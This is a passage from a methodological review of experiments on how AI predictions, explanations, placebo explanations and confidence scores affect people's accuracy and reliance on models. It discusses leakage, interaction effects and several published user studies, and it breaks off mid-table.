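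The 6.5 points for the heatmap alone may also depend on how the participants were trained. They first worked through three reviews with the correct answers, and one participant noticed that highlighted uses of "my" and "I" were most common in the deceptive one. Lai and Tan suspect that the heatmap might not have helped at all without those reviews. Any study with an explanation-only condition also has to check for leakage, which is how much an explanation reveals the hidden prediction.

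Interactions can be negative too. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had people answer trivia questions with the help of a model's ten best guesses, highlighted words in the question, and related passages from the model's training data. They switched each kind of help on or off independently, giving eight combinations. Among novices, guesses and passages together helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that too much information on the screen can distract players. A passage about the right answer may also make the guess partly redundant. The novice results come from only 600 answered questions spread over the eight combinations, so this interaction is uncertain as well.

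An interaction can even appear on one scale and not on another. In an invented example from Kahan and colleagues, a treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome from 50% to 33.3% in patients who don't receive a second treatment, and from 9.1% to 4.8% in those who do. The interaction is large in percentage points, because the risk falls by 16.7 points in the first group and 4.3 in the second. But the treatment halves the odds in both groups, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. In Lai and Tan's study, the heatmap multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 without the label and 1.6 with it, so the interaction is positive on both scales.

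### Why the split depends on the order

The label and the heatmap together raised accuracy by 21.4 points, from 51.1% to 72.5%. How much of this gain we attribute to each depends on which one we add first.

| | Credited to the prediction | Credited to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction added first | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Explanation added first | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 12.85 | 8.55 |

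Each row adds up to 21.4. The two components look equally important in the first row, while the prediction contributes more than twice as much in the second. The rows differ because the 4.1-point interaction is credited to whichever component is added second. More data could not show which row is right, because they measure different effects. A team that already displays predictions and is considering adding heatmaps should use the 10.6-point figure. A team that displays both and is considering hiding the predictions should expect to lose 14.9 points.

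The average has some appeal because it treats both components alike. If the groups are the same size, it is also the result of a common analysis that compares everyone who saw the label with everyone who didn't. But unless the interaction is zero, 8.55 is not the effect of the heatmap either with or without the label. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that researchers often compare groups other than the ones in which they want to know the effect. It recommends describing the target effect clearly, including whether it applies with or without the other treatment.

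None of these numbers measures how much information the explanation contains. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation can't improve the expected performance of an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the prediction. The proof assumes that the explanation is computed from the case and the prediction, so the explanation gives the reasoner no new information about the right answer. If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the prediction adds no information either.

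Real annotators are not ideal reasoners, and a heatmap may draw their attention to words they would have overlooked. It may also make the model look more credible. The measured effect of an explanation given the prediction includes both effects, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that people understood the explanation or used it well. The proof does not cover a rationale that quotes web pages the annotator hasn't seen, since those pages can contain new evidence.

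### Random heatmaps and statements of accuracy

Lai and Tan included a condition that helps distinguish these possibilities. Some participants saw the predicted label with a random heatmap, which highlighted the same number of words as the real one, but randomly chosen. Others saw the label with a statement of the model's accuracy. The table gives accuracy and agreement with the model as percentages.

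| Shown with the predicted label | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Random heatmap | 69.3 | 73.4 |
| Real heatmap | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| "Accuracy of approximately 50%" | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| The same, with "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| "Accuracy of approximately 87%" | 74.6 | 79.6 |

The random heatmap raised agreement by 9.0 points and the real one by 14.3. So highlights that carried no information about the model's reasons produced more than half of the real heatmap's effect on agreement. Lai and Tan found the real heatmap's advantage in agreement statistically significant, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. In a reanalysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues estimate that the real heatmap added 10 points to the accuracy of people who saw the label (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and the random heatmap added 7 (3 to 10). Later studies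 use placebo explanations like the random heatmap more systematically.

Participants who read that the model was about 50% accurate agreed with it 10.1 points more often than those who read nothing about its accuracy. This is surprising because half of the reviews were genuine, so a model with 50% accuracy would be no better than a coin toss and people would have no reason to follow it. The participants who read this statement were also 8.2 points more accurate themselves, because the model was actually right 87% of the time.

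Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this increase. This suggests that many participants hadn't understood what 50% meant and had perhaps taken any mention of accuracy as a recommendation. In both cases, a message that should have discouraged people from following the model did not make them less accurate.

### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

In this study, almost anything that made people agree with the model was likely to make them more accurate. Participants without help were right about half the time, and the model was right 87% of the time. Suppose that some added material makes people adopt the model's label in a fraction s of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, whether or not the label is correct. Then

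new accuracy = (1 − s) × old accuracy + s × model's accuracy

People who switch to the model's label indiscriminately move towards the model's accuracy, even if they learn nothing about the cases from the material. Participants who saw only the label were right 61.9% of the time, and the model was right 87% of the time. If the heatmap had made participants adopt the label in 40% of their remaining disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to 0.6 × 61.9 + 0.4 × 87 = 71.9%. The observed accuracy with the heatmap was 72.5%.

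Participants' agreement with right and wrong predictions supports this interpretation. The heatmap raised agreement with correct predictions by 14.3 points, from 65.1% to 79.4%, and with incorrect ones by 14.1 points, from 60.0% to 74.1%, so it gave participants little help in telling when the model was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was right far more often than it was wrong. But the model was wrong on only about 40 reviews, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in spotting its errors.

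The large shifts towards the model are also not clear evidence of anchoring in the strict sense. Someone who always followed the model's label would have scored 87%, more than any group in the study. On average, participants gave the model less weight than its accuracy justified, although most of them had no way of knowing how accurate it was.

The same shift is harmful when the model is worse than the people using it. In an invented example, annotators who see a model's labels without explanations are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Adding an explanation makes them adopt the model's label in 40% of the cases where they disagree with the model, whether the label is right or wrong.

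| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without explanation | 70% | 55% |
| Agreement with explanation | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy without explanation | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 81% | 69% |

Annotators disagree with 45 of every 100 labels from the weaker model. They are right in 30 of those cases and the model is right in 15. If they switch to the model's label in 40% of each group, they lose 12 correct answers and gain 6, so accuracy falls by 6 points. With the stronger model, switching at the same rate loses 3 correct answers and gains 9, so accuracy rises by 6 points. The explanation would therefore appear to improve decisions in a study that used only the stronger model and to worsen them in a study that used only the weaker one, although it affects people's behaviour in the same way in both.

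In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) point out that in studies like Lai and Tan's, an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the model. They designed an experiment to avoid this problem. Participants estimated what share of people would consider an online comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model had misjudged, and the model was right on only 37.5% of the final set. They told participants who saw the model's predictions that it was "not entirely reliable". The explanation highlighted words and phrases that the model treated as toxic. Each condition had 80 participants.

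| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 54.4% | 43.2% |
| Explanation-only | 51.4% | 43.6% |
| Prediction-only | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| Combined | 52.4% | 53.3% |

The prediction alone raised agreement by 10.3 points, about as much as predictions raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's study. But accuracy in this study fell by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The explanation changed agreement by less than half a point, with or without the prediction. These results show that predictions can influence people considerably without making them more accurate. They don't establish that Lai and Tan's heatmaps worked only by persuasion, since the tasks and explanations were different.

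The explanation changed the kinds of errors people made, which these averages don't show. Compared with the blind condition, people who saw only the highlights missed more toxic comments (the false negative rate rose from 27.6% to 35.3%) but wrongly marked fewer comments as toxic (the false positive rate fell from 17.9% to 13.3%). These changes partly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Carton and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked signs of toxicity elsewhere in the comment.

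## Showing explanations without predictions

Explanation-only is the hardest of the four conditions in the two-by-two design to build, because most explanations support one answer and so reveal it. For example, the fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues used produced this reasoning about a sentence on strawberries: "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C". Even if the label "accurate" underneath were deleted, readers could easily infer it from the reasoning.

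### Removing the prediction

Researchers can start from the display used in the combined condition and take out everything that shows which answer the model gave:

- **The label**, along with any probability attached to it.
- **The confidence score.** "92% likely to be accurate" restates the label. "92% confident" doesn't, but it tells people how far to trust the answer once they have guessed it.
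- **Colours, signs and arrows that mark a class.** Many heatmaps use one colour for words that favour each answer. Lai and Tan avoided this by using a single colour.
- **Verdict words in a rationale**, such as "confirms", "contradicts" or "misleading", and any concluding sentence.

The combined condition should then use the same stripped explanation, with the prediction added. If the combined group sees a two-colour heatmap while the explanation-only group sees one colour, comparing the groups mixes the effect of the prediction with the effect of the colours.

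Removing the prediction can also make an explanation useless. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw how strongly each feature of a house counted as evidence for or against the model's predicted price, but not the prediction itself. In a smaller follow-up where people explained their answers, those in this condition often ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for. A weak result in an explanation-only condition may therefore mean only that the explanation makes no sense without the prediction.

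### Checking for leakage

Researchers can measure leakage, or how much an explanation reveals the hidden prediction, with a guessing check:

1. Recruit people who take no part in the main study.
2. Show them each explanation without the case it belongs to. For a heatmap, this means listing the highlighted words.
3. Ask them to guess the model's label, and pay them for each correct guess.
4. Compare their score with what they could have achieved without the explanation.

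The guessers shouldn't see the case, because they might get the label right by solving the case themselves. The comparison score is 50% only if there are two labels and the model gives each equally often. If the model labels 80% of sentences "accurate", someone who always guesses "accurate" will score 80% without reading the explanations, so it's easiest to run the check on a set balanced between the model's labels.

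Suppose guessers score 80% on a balanced set with two labels. If each explanation either gives the label away completely or leaves the guesser tossing a coin, the share x that gives it away satisfies x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.8, so x is 60%. Now suppose that displaying the label raises agreement with the model from 50% to 70%, that people who infer the label react just as if they had seen it, and that the explanation has no other effect. Agreement in the four conditions will be:

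| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 50% | 62% |
| Prediction | 70% | 70% |

The explanation alone appears to have an effect of 12 points, although people used it only to work out the label. The effect of the prediction given the explanation falls from 20 points to 8, and the interaction is −12. An explanation that persuaded people by its content, and whose influence overlapped with the label's, could produce the same table. So when people guess the label correctly 80% of the time, the explanation-only condition cannot show that the explanation influences them independently of the prediction.

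The explanation-only condition still shows what would happen if a labelling tool displayed the explanation and hid the label, which may be all a team needs to know. Leakage doesn't affect the comparison between the prediction-only and combined conditions, since everyone in those two groups sees the label.

The guessing score only approximates how much an explanation reveals to annotators in the main study. Annotators may not try to work out the label as guessers do, but they also see the case, which can make an explanation easier to decode. Comparing two more groups who guess the label from the case, one with the explanation and one without, would show how much the explanation reveals in context.

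Leakage can be severe even with very short explanations. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), two annotators saw only five words from each of 200 film reviews, in shuffled order, and judged whether the review was positive or negative. Their answers matched the classifier's output 89% of the time when the words were chosen by the classifier's attention weights (numbers that show which words it drew on most), and 73.5% of the time when they were chosen by a gradient-based method. The researchers also trained a system to communicate the classifier's answer, and people could then recover it 97% of the time from fewer than three words per review. *The Explanation Game* treats a high score as success because its aim is communication, but in an explanation-only condition such a score means that the label isn't really hidden. Leakage would probably be lower for Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, since few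 people know which words suggest deception.

Leakage is not necessarily a fault in an explanation, since good reasons for an answer tend to point to it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes scores that account for leakage when a simulator predicts a model's output. It estimates that human-written explanations reveal the label about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. But if a measure ignores leakage, an explanation can score well just by revealing the answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) compared explanation methods by how well language models could use them to predict a classifier's output. In the anonymised version of the test, a mock explanation that only named the predicted class beat every real method.

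### Learning more without the recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) is an early demonstration that hiding a prediction can make people use an explanation better. Gajos and Mamykina measured how much people learned from an AI's help, on the assumption that people learn only if they think about what they read. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, one before the help, one with it and one after.

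Every participant completed three conditions, with different facts in each. In the minimal feedback condition, they learned only whether their answer was right. In the explanation feedback condition, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the third condition, a simulated AI helped them, and the form of help varied between experiments. In Experiment 1, the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation before participants answered. In Experiment 2, it gave both after participants had chosen an answer, which they could then revise. In Experiment 3, it gave only the explanation.

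Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement by normalised change. If a participant answers a share p of questions correctly at first and a share q later, normalised change is

The value is (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is larger than p, (q − p) / p if q is smaller, and 0 if they are equal.

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because they made half of the possible improvement. The change from the first question to the second on each fact measures the immediate benefit of the help, and the change from the first to the third measures learning. The table shows the averages.

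| Help from the AI | Participants | Immediate benefit: AI | Immediate benefit: minimal feedback | Learning: AI | Learning: minimal feedback | Learning: explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | .341 | .167 | .206 | .189 | .325 |
| Both, after a first answer | 268 | .391 | .110 | .121 | .157 | .354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | .422 | .158 | .342 | .138 | .320 |

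All three kinds of help improved people's answers while the help was available. Only the explanation by itself led to more learning than minimal feedback (.342 against .138), and people learned about as much from it as from explanation feedback. A replication of the third experiment with a new sample (the paper gives its size as both 270 and 300) led to the same conclusions. Participants in the first two experiments saw the same kind of explanation but apparently learned little from it when they were also given the answer.

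But the explanations in the third experiment nearly gave the answer. If participants had to find the meal with more carbohydrates and read that milk is a significant source of them, they only needed to spot the milk. They could therefore easily infer the hidden prediction, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that work independently of a prediction. It does suggest that people learn more when they have to take the last step to the answer themselves.

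Participants also read that the simulated AI could make mistakes, but it was always right, so the experiments can't show whether hiding its recommendation reduces over-reliance. People might have learned false facts from a faulty AI as readily as they learned true ones from this one.

The comparison of .342 with .206 is between two separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Most participants were unpaid volunteers in the first experiment and paid crowdworkers in the third. The replication used only volunteers, which makes this difference a less likely explanation. The displays also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, since people also learned from explanation feedback, which had no such emphasis. An experiment that randomly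 assigned people to the two designs would show whether the design caused the difference.

The benefit may vary between people. Participants who said in a short questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than the others did (.388 vs. .255). The two groups didn't differ detectably in the conditions without AI.

### Ten ways to display a fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested displays with and without a verdict on a model that did make mistakes. Their fact-checking model works in steps. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations as evidence, explains how the evidence bears on each claim, and judges the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers could show or hide the output of these steps, and they divided a pool of crowdworkers into ten groups with no overlap:

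| Groups | What raters saw from the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (the blind condition) |
| 1 | Search queries and results |
| 1 | Search results and the selected evidence |
| 6 | Different combinations of evidence with reasoning, judgments and confidence |
| 1 | A "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" |

On average, each group had 72 people, who rated about 36 sentences each. Raters in all ten groups could search the web themselves. The displays carried warnings that the information could be misleading.

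The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences, on which the model was right less often than unassisted raters. Raters who saw search results with selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% in the blind condition. (A figure caption gives the blind result as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and only that number fits the breakdown below.) None of the other eight displays made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. Raters were right 68.7% of the time with the search results but no selected evidence, and 64.9% with the debate.

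Separating the sentences by whether the model's hidden or displayed judgment was right shows why the fuller displays didn't help:

| | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last number isn't in the paper but can be estimated from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and judgments did best when the model was right, but lost most of that advantage when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict helped less when the model was right but did no harm when it was wrong. The 8-point gain was statistically significant, but the 2.5-point difference was not.

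Jain and colleagues found over-reliance with three displays, all of which included the model's judgment: one added a confidence score, one added evidence and reasoning, and one added all of these. Accuracy on the model's errors was lower than in the blind condition for the judgment alone and for the two displays that had reasoning or confidence but no judgment, but these differences were not statistically detectable.

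The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of the judgment alone. The estimated effect of a judgment with confidence, which counted as over-reliance, was −0.356 on the log-odds scale (p = .042). The estimates for the three displays without detectable over-reliance ranged from −0.172 to −0.343, with p-values as low as about .054. The strongest of these was almost as large as the effect of a judgment with confidence. The experiment does give good evidence that people over-rely on a judgment with reasoning, where the effects were about twice as large.

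Support for the advantage of showing evidence is also modest, because the p-value of .023 comes from one of nine comparisons with the same blind condition. Evidence did significantly better than the debate and a judgment with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accurate raters, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%. This difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

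In a further round, 264 people used the evidence display to rate the 280 difficult sentences. The researchers combined the majority vote on those sentences with the model's own labels for the rest. The combined labels were right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when unassisted raters handled the difficult ones and 87.7% for the model alone. Some of that gain may come from experience, because people from all the earlier experiments could take part.

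Experience mattered in the last wave of experiments. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, and showing evidence no longer detectably improved accuracy. The full display with reasoning, judgments and confidence significantly reduced accuracy, to 70.0%. This wave is harder to interpret than the ten-group experiment because the same people could take part in several conditions, so habits from one display could have carried over to another. Still, it suggests that a display that helps new annotators may be a poor choice a few months later.

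Showing evidence may also be a poor choice on easier sentences. The ten-group comparison used cases selected because the model was unsure. Where the model was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence because they pushed raters towards answers that were usually right.

### Evidence about the case

Unlike a heatmap, quoted evidence can tell people something new about the case. A quotation about strawberries from a nutrition database, for example, would be just as informative if a librarian had found it. The 6-point gain from evidence may therefore come from facts about the case rather than from any insight into the model.

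The results fit this reading. If the evidence had influenced raters only by revealing the model's judgment, it should have made them less accurate where that judgment was wrong, and it didn't. The evidence probably still revealed the judgment to some extent, because Jain and colleagues took it from a run that had reached the model's final verdict, and that run may have picked quotations that favoured the verdict. They don't report checking whether raters could guess the verdict, so it's unclear how often they could.

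People can even use evidence instead of the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) piloted a fact-checking task in which people decided whether a claim was true, given an AI's verdict, an explanation and two source documents. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the verdict and the explanation. They therefore asked people to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. In the experiment that followed, with 208 participants, people still named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong.

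A study of how explanations affect people should therefore keep the evidence the same in all four conditions. If everyone can read the same quotations, and only some people see the model's reasoning about them, the difference between the groups comes from the reasoning. Researchers could test whether the model's choice of evidence matters by giving another group the same number of quotations, chosen by someone who hasn't seen the model's answer. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, no group saw the quoted evidence with a judgment but without reasoning, so the experiment can't show what the judgment adds to the evidence alone.

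### Evidence for and against each answer

Hiding the model's answer leaves a deeper problem unsolved if the explanation still covers only that answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that such a tool still gives a recommendation, just after a delay. People learn why the model's choice might be right but get no help assessing alternatives. The paper attributes both over-reliance and under-reliance largely to fixation on one hypothesis. It proposes "evaluative AI", in which tools present evidence for and against whichever hypothesis a person wants to examine.

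His example is the diagnosis of skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible conditions to three plausible ones, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can do the same for the other two before deciding for herself. This is also useful to an experimenter because the explanation has the same form for every answer, so participants can't tell from its presence alone which answer the model would predict.

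Le and colleagues tested the proposal with their house prices. A third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, but no prediction. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% |
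| Evidence on all three categories | 53% | 24% |

The second group agreed with the model less often whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if people ignored evidence they couldn't interpret. The third group was more selective, agreeing with right predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the first group and 5 in the second. It also scored best on a measure that combines accuracy with well-placed confidence, although the differences were small. There was no blind condition, so the 53% doesn't measure influence.

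Showing people the evidence about every possible answer can still reveal the prediction. The model in this experiment predicted the category with the most total evidence in its favour, so anyone who compared the three displays could work out the prediction. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high. In the follow-up where people explained their answers, everyone who saw the evidence about all three categories chose medium.

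The debate display in the fact-checking experiment was another attempt to present both sides. It didn't make raters more accurate, but it didn't lead to detectable over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues note that their model wasn't trained to argue for both answers, and that the display had twice as much text as the next longest one, so many raters may have stopped reading.

Miller expects people to find his approach more demanding, and admits that those who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their three groups, but in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* people took 48.5 seconds per decision when exploring evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation. Unlike the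 recommendation, though, exploring didn't significantly lower the amount of evidence they required before saying yes. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where people have time to explore the options. That description fits a pathologist with a difficult slide better than a crowdworker with several hundred sentences to label.

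## Varying the explanation while the prediction stays the same

A team whose labelling tool already displays predictions may only want to know whether adding explanations would improve people's answers. In the two-by-two design, that effect is the difference between the combined and prediction-only conditions. To measure it, researchers show every group the same predictions on the same cases and change only the explanation. They don't have to worry about leakage, because everyone can see the prediction. They also don't need groups without predictions, so they can use the participants who would have been in those groups to compare several explanations, including deliberately bad ones.

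*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 320 online participants. Half judged from a table of facts whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The other half judged whether a person in an old census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right in two thirds to three quarters of the cases. For each task, one group saw only the predictions, and three others also saw rationales written by GPT-4o, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style depending on the group. Each of the eight groups had 40 people. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

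The type of explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = .44), but it did affect how often participants followed the prediction (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = .03). In pairwise comparisons, only the neutral rationales raised reliance significantly above the prediction-only level. Reliance was lower with the extremely persuasive rationales than with the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

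Participants who saw rationales followed wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was larger than the increase for correct predictions. That would explain why they relied on the model more without becoming more accurate. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

### Keeping everything else equal

Random assignment deals with differences between people, but it can't remove differences that come with the explanations themselves. Several things can vary by accident:

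- The predictions may change with the explanation, because a language model often writes both at once. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the three styles of prompt produced different predictions on 2 of 58 census cases and 3 of 58 student cases. The researchers used only cases where the predictions matched.
- The cases may differ if one method fails to produce a usable explanation for some of them. Researchers then have to drop those cases for every group.
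- The accuracy that people experience depends on which cases they see. Marusich and colleagues drew each participant's 20 cases at random from 46, so the model looked better to some participants than to others. This should average out across groups, but it adds noise.
- Stated confidence can differ even when no group sees a percentage, since "the evidence clearly shows" sounds more certain than "the evidence suggests".
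- Explanations take time to read, and people may use that time to think about the case. Marusich and colleagues displayed their rationales word by word and showed the answer buttons only at the end, so people with rationales had to look at each case for longer before answering.
- A longer explanation may seem more thorough. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the researchers edited two kinds of explanation to similar lengths, but the group without an explanation saw a single sentence that restated the model's verdict and certainty.

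Reading time and length are especially hard to match when one group has nothing to read. Researchers can give that group material that matches the explanation in length and appearance but contains no information about the model's reasons.

### Placebos and other control explanations

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes two properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people. A good placebo explanation is plausible without being faithful. With a placebo group, researchers can divide the effect of a real explanation into two parts:

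real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The first difference on the right is the effect of showing any explanation, and the second is the effect of the real explanation's content. If the real explanation and the placebo improve on no explanation by the same amount, the improvement comes from the presence of an explanation and not from its content. Lai and Tan's results partly fit this pattern, since their random heatmap produced more than half as much extra agreement as the real one.

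Other controls test more specific possibilities. Each row of the table assumes that the real explanation does better than the control.

| Control shown with the same prediction | What can't fully account for the real explanation's effect |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The prediction |
| Random highlights or empty text | Having something extra to look at, or the impression that the model is transparent |
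| A faithful explanation of a different model | Realistic-looking material about the same case |
| A fluent rationale unrelated to the model's reasons | Confident, well-written prose |

If people notice that a placebo's highlights are nonsense, they may trust the prediction less than they would with no explanation. The real explanation will then produce more trust than the placebo even if its content is useless, so a study with a placebo also needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation.

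Written rationales have the opposite problem. A rationale unrelated to the model's reasons can still contain a good argument about the case. If it helps people as much as a faithful rationale does, they may still be learning from its content, but about the case rather than the model. To rule this out, researchers have to make the placebo rationale uninformative about the case as well.

### Faulty heatmaps

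Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, compared real heatmaps with several of these controls. They asked 1,058 crowdworkers to guess people's ages from photographs and showed most of them a model's guess. The real heatmaps mainly marked the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The faulty but realistic heatmaps came from a different model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had darkened or brightened according to the person's age. These heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps marked a patch near the edge of the photograph. All three kinds appeared with the same guesses from the same model.

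| What people saw | Average error in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Model's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Guess and real heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Guess and the other model's heatmap | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |

The model's guess clearly helped, but none of the differences between the last four rows was statistically significant. The heatmaps also had no significant effect on how close people's answers were to the model's guess, even where that guess was poor. People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. One person noticed that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded about right.

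Another condition worked as a placebo. The researchers introduced the model as a teammate named Pat, with a picture, but didn't explain how it estimated ages. The average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real heatmaps.

These results give no sign that showing people a heatmap helped. Whether the heatmap's content mattered is less clear. The average error was 0.7 years smaller with real heatmaps than with random ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 1.4 years, calculated from the published intervals. Seeing the model's guess reduced the average error by 1.6 years, so the experiment doesn't rule out that replacing random heatmaps with real ones helps almost as much as showing the guess. Chu and colleagues gave people only a short guide to reading the heatmaps, and people with more training might have used them better.

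### Bogus rationales

People might find a fluent paragraph harder to dismiss than a misplaced patch of colour. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested this with "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to the model. Eighty people listened to extracts from ten Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and decided whether each song had come first or last. They then saw what they believed were an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half also saw explanations written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction.

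When the supposed AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. People with explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI on a questionnaire, but only 31 participants completed it. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and no one remarked on this, although participants had read that the AI was given only the artist, country and lyrics.

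The experiment suggests that people can find a baseless rationale plausible without acting on it. But the participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it whatever they read. The study also had no group that saw faithful explanations, so it can't show whether those would have influenced people's answers more.

The AI's predictions also differed from person to person. The researchers generated them from each person's first answers, so that the AI would contradict people about half the time and be right on exactly half of the songs. People who did well at first therefore saw different predictions from people who did badly. The group with explanations got 70% of their first answers right and the other group got 63%, so the predictions differed between the groups as well.

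### The same explanation for right and wrong decisions

A model that has misread a case may give both a wrong answer and a strange explanation. If people then reject the answer, it's hard to tell whether they did so because the answer was wrong or because the explanation was strange. Researchers can separate the two effects by attaching the same explanation to a right answer and a wrong one.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) did this with pictures of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI classified each situation as dangerous or not dangerous, and its explanation consisted of five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. Each of 64 sets of pictures appeared once with each decision. The 59 participants first said whether the decision was correct. They then saw the explanation and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

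The researchers varied what the five pictures had in common with the original. For example, if all five showed someone at the same distance from the tracks, this suggested that the AI used distance in its decision, and if the distance varied, that the AI didn't use it.

| Feature of the original picture | Rating if the five pictures shared it | Rating if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
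| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People paid attention to the content of these explanations, since they gave higher ratings when the AI seemed to use relevant features. But they did not give lower ratings when the background stayed the same, although an instruction video had warned that too much similarity could be a bad sign. Lower ratings would have been warranted because an AI that relies on the background may fail when the scene changes. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 did the reverse.

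So people may react to an explanation's content and still miss the part that exposes a flaw. But the study measured people's opinions of the AI, which don't necessarily predict whether they will follow its next wrong decision.

### Adding explanations to a confidence score

An explanation may help people just by showing them how sure the model is, which a percentage could do more simply. To find out whether the explanation does more than that, researchers can show the model's confidence to all participants.

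Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, varied the explanation while keeping the prediction the same for people who worked in legal jobs. Participants had up to seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it, or wasn't covered by it. They could reveal a language model's answer and its confidence. One group could see only the answer and confidence, another also saw the agreement's most influential words highlighted, and another also saw three examples from the model's training data.

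| Help available | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
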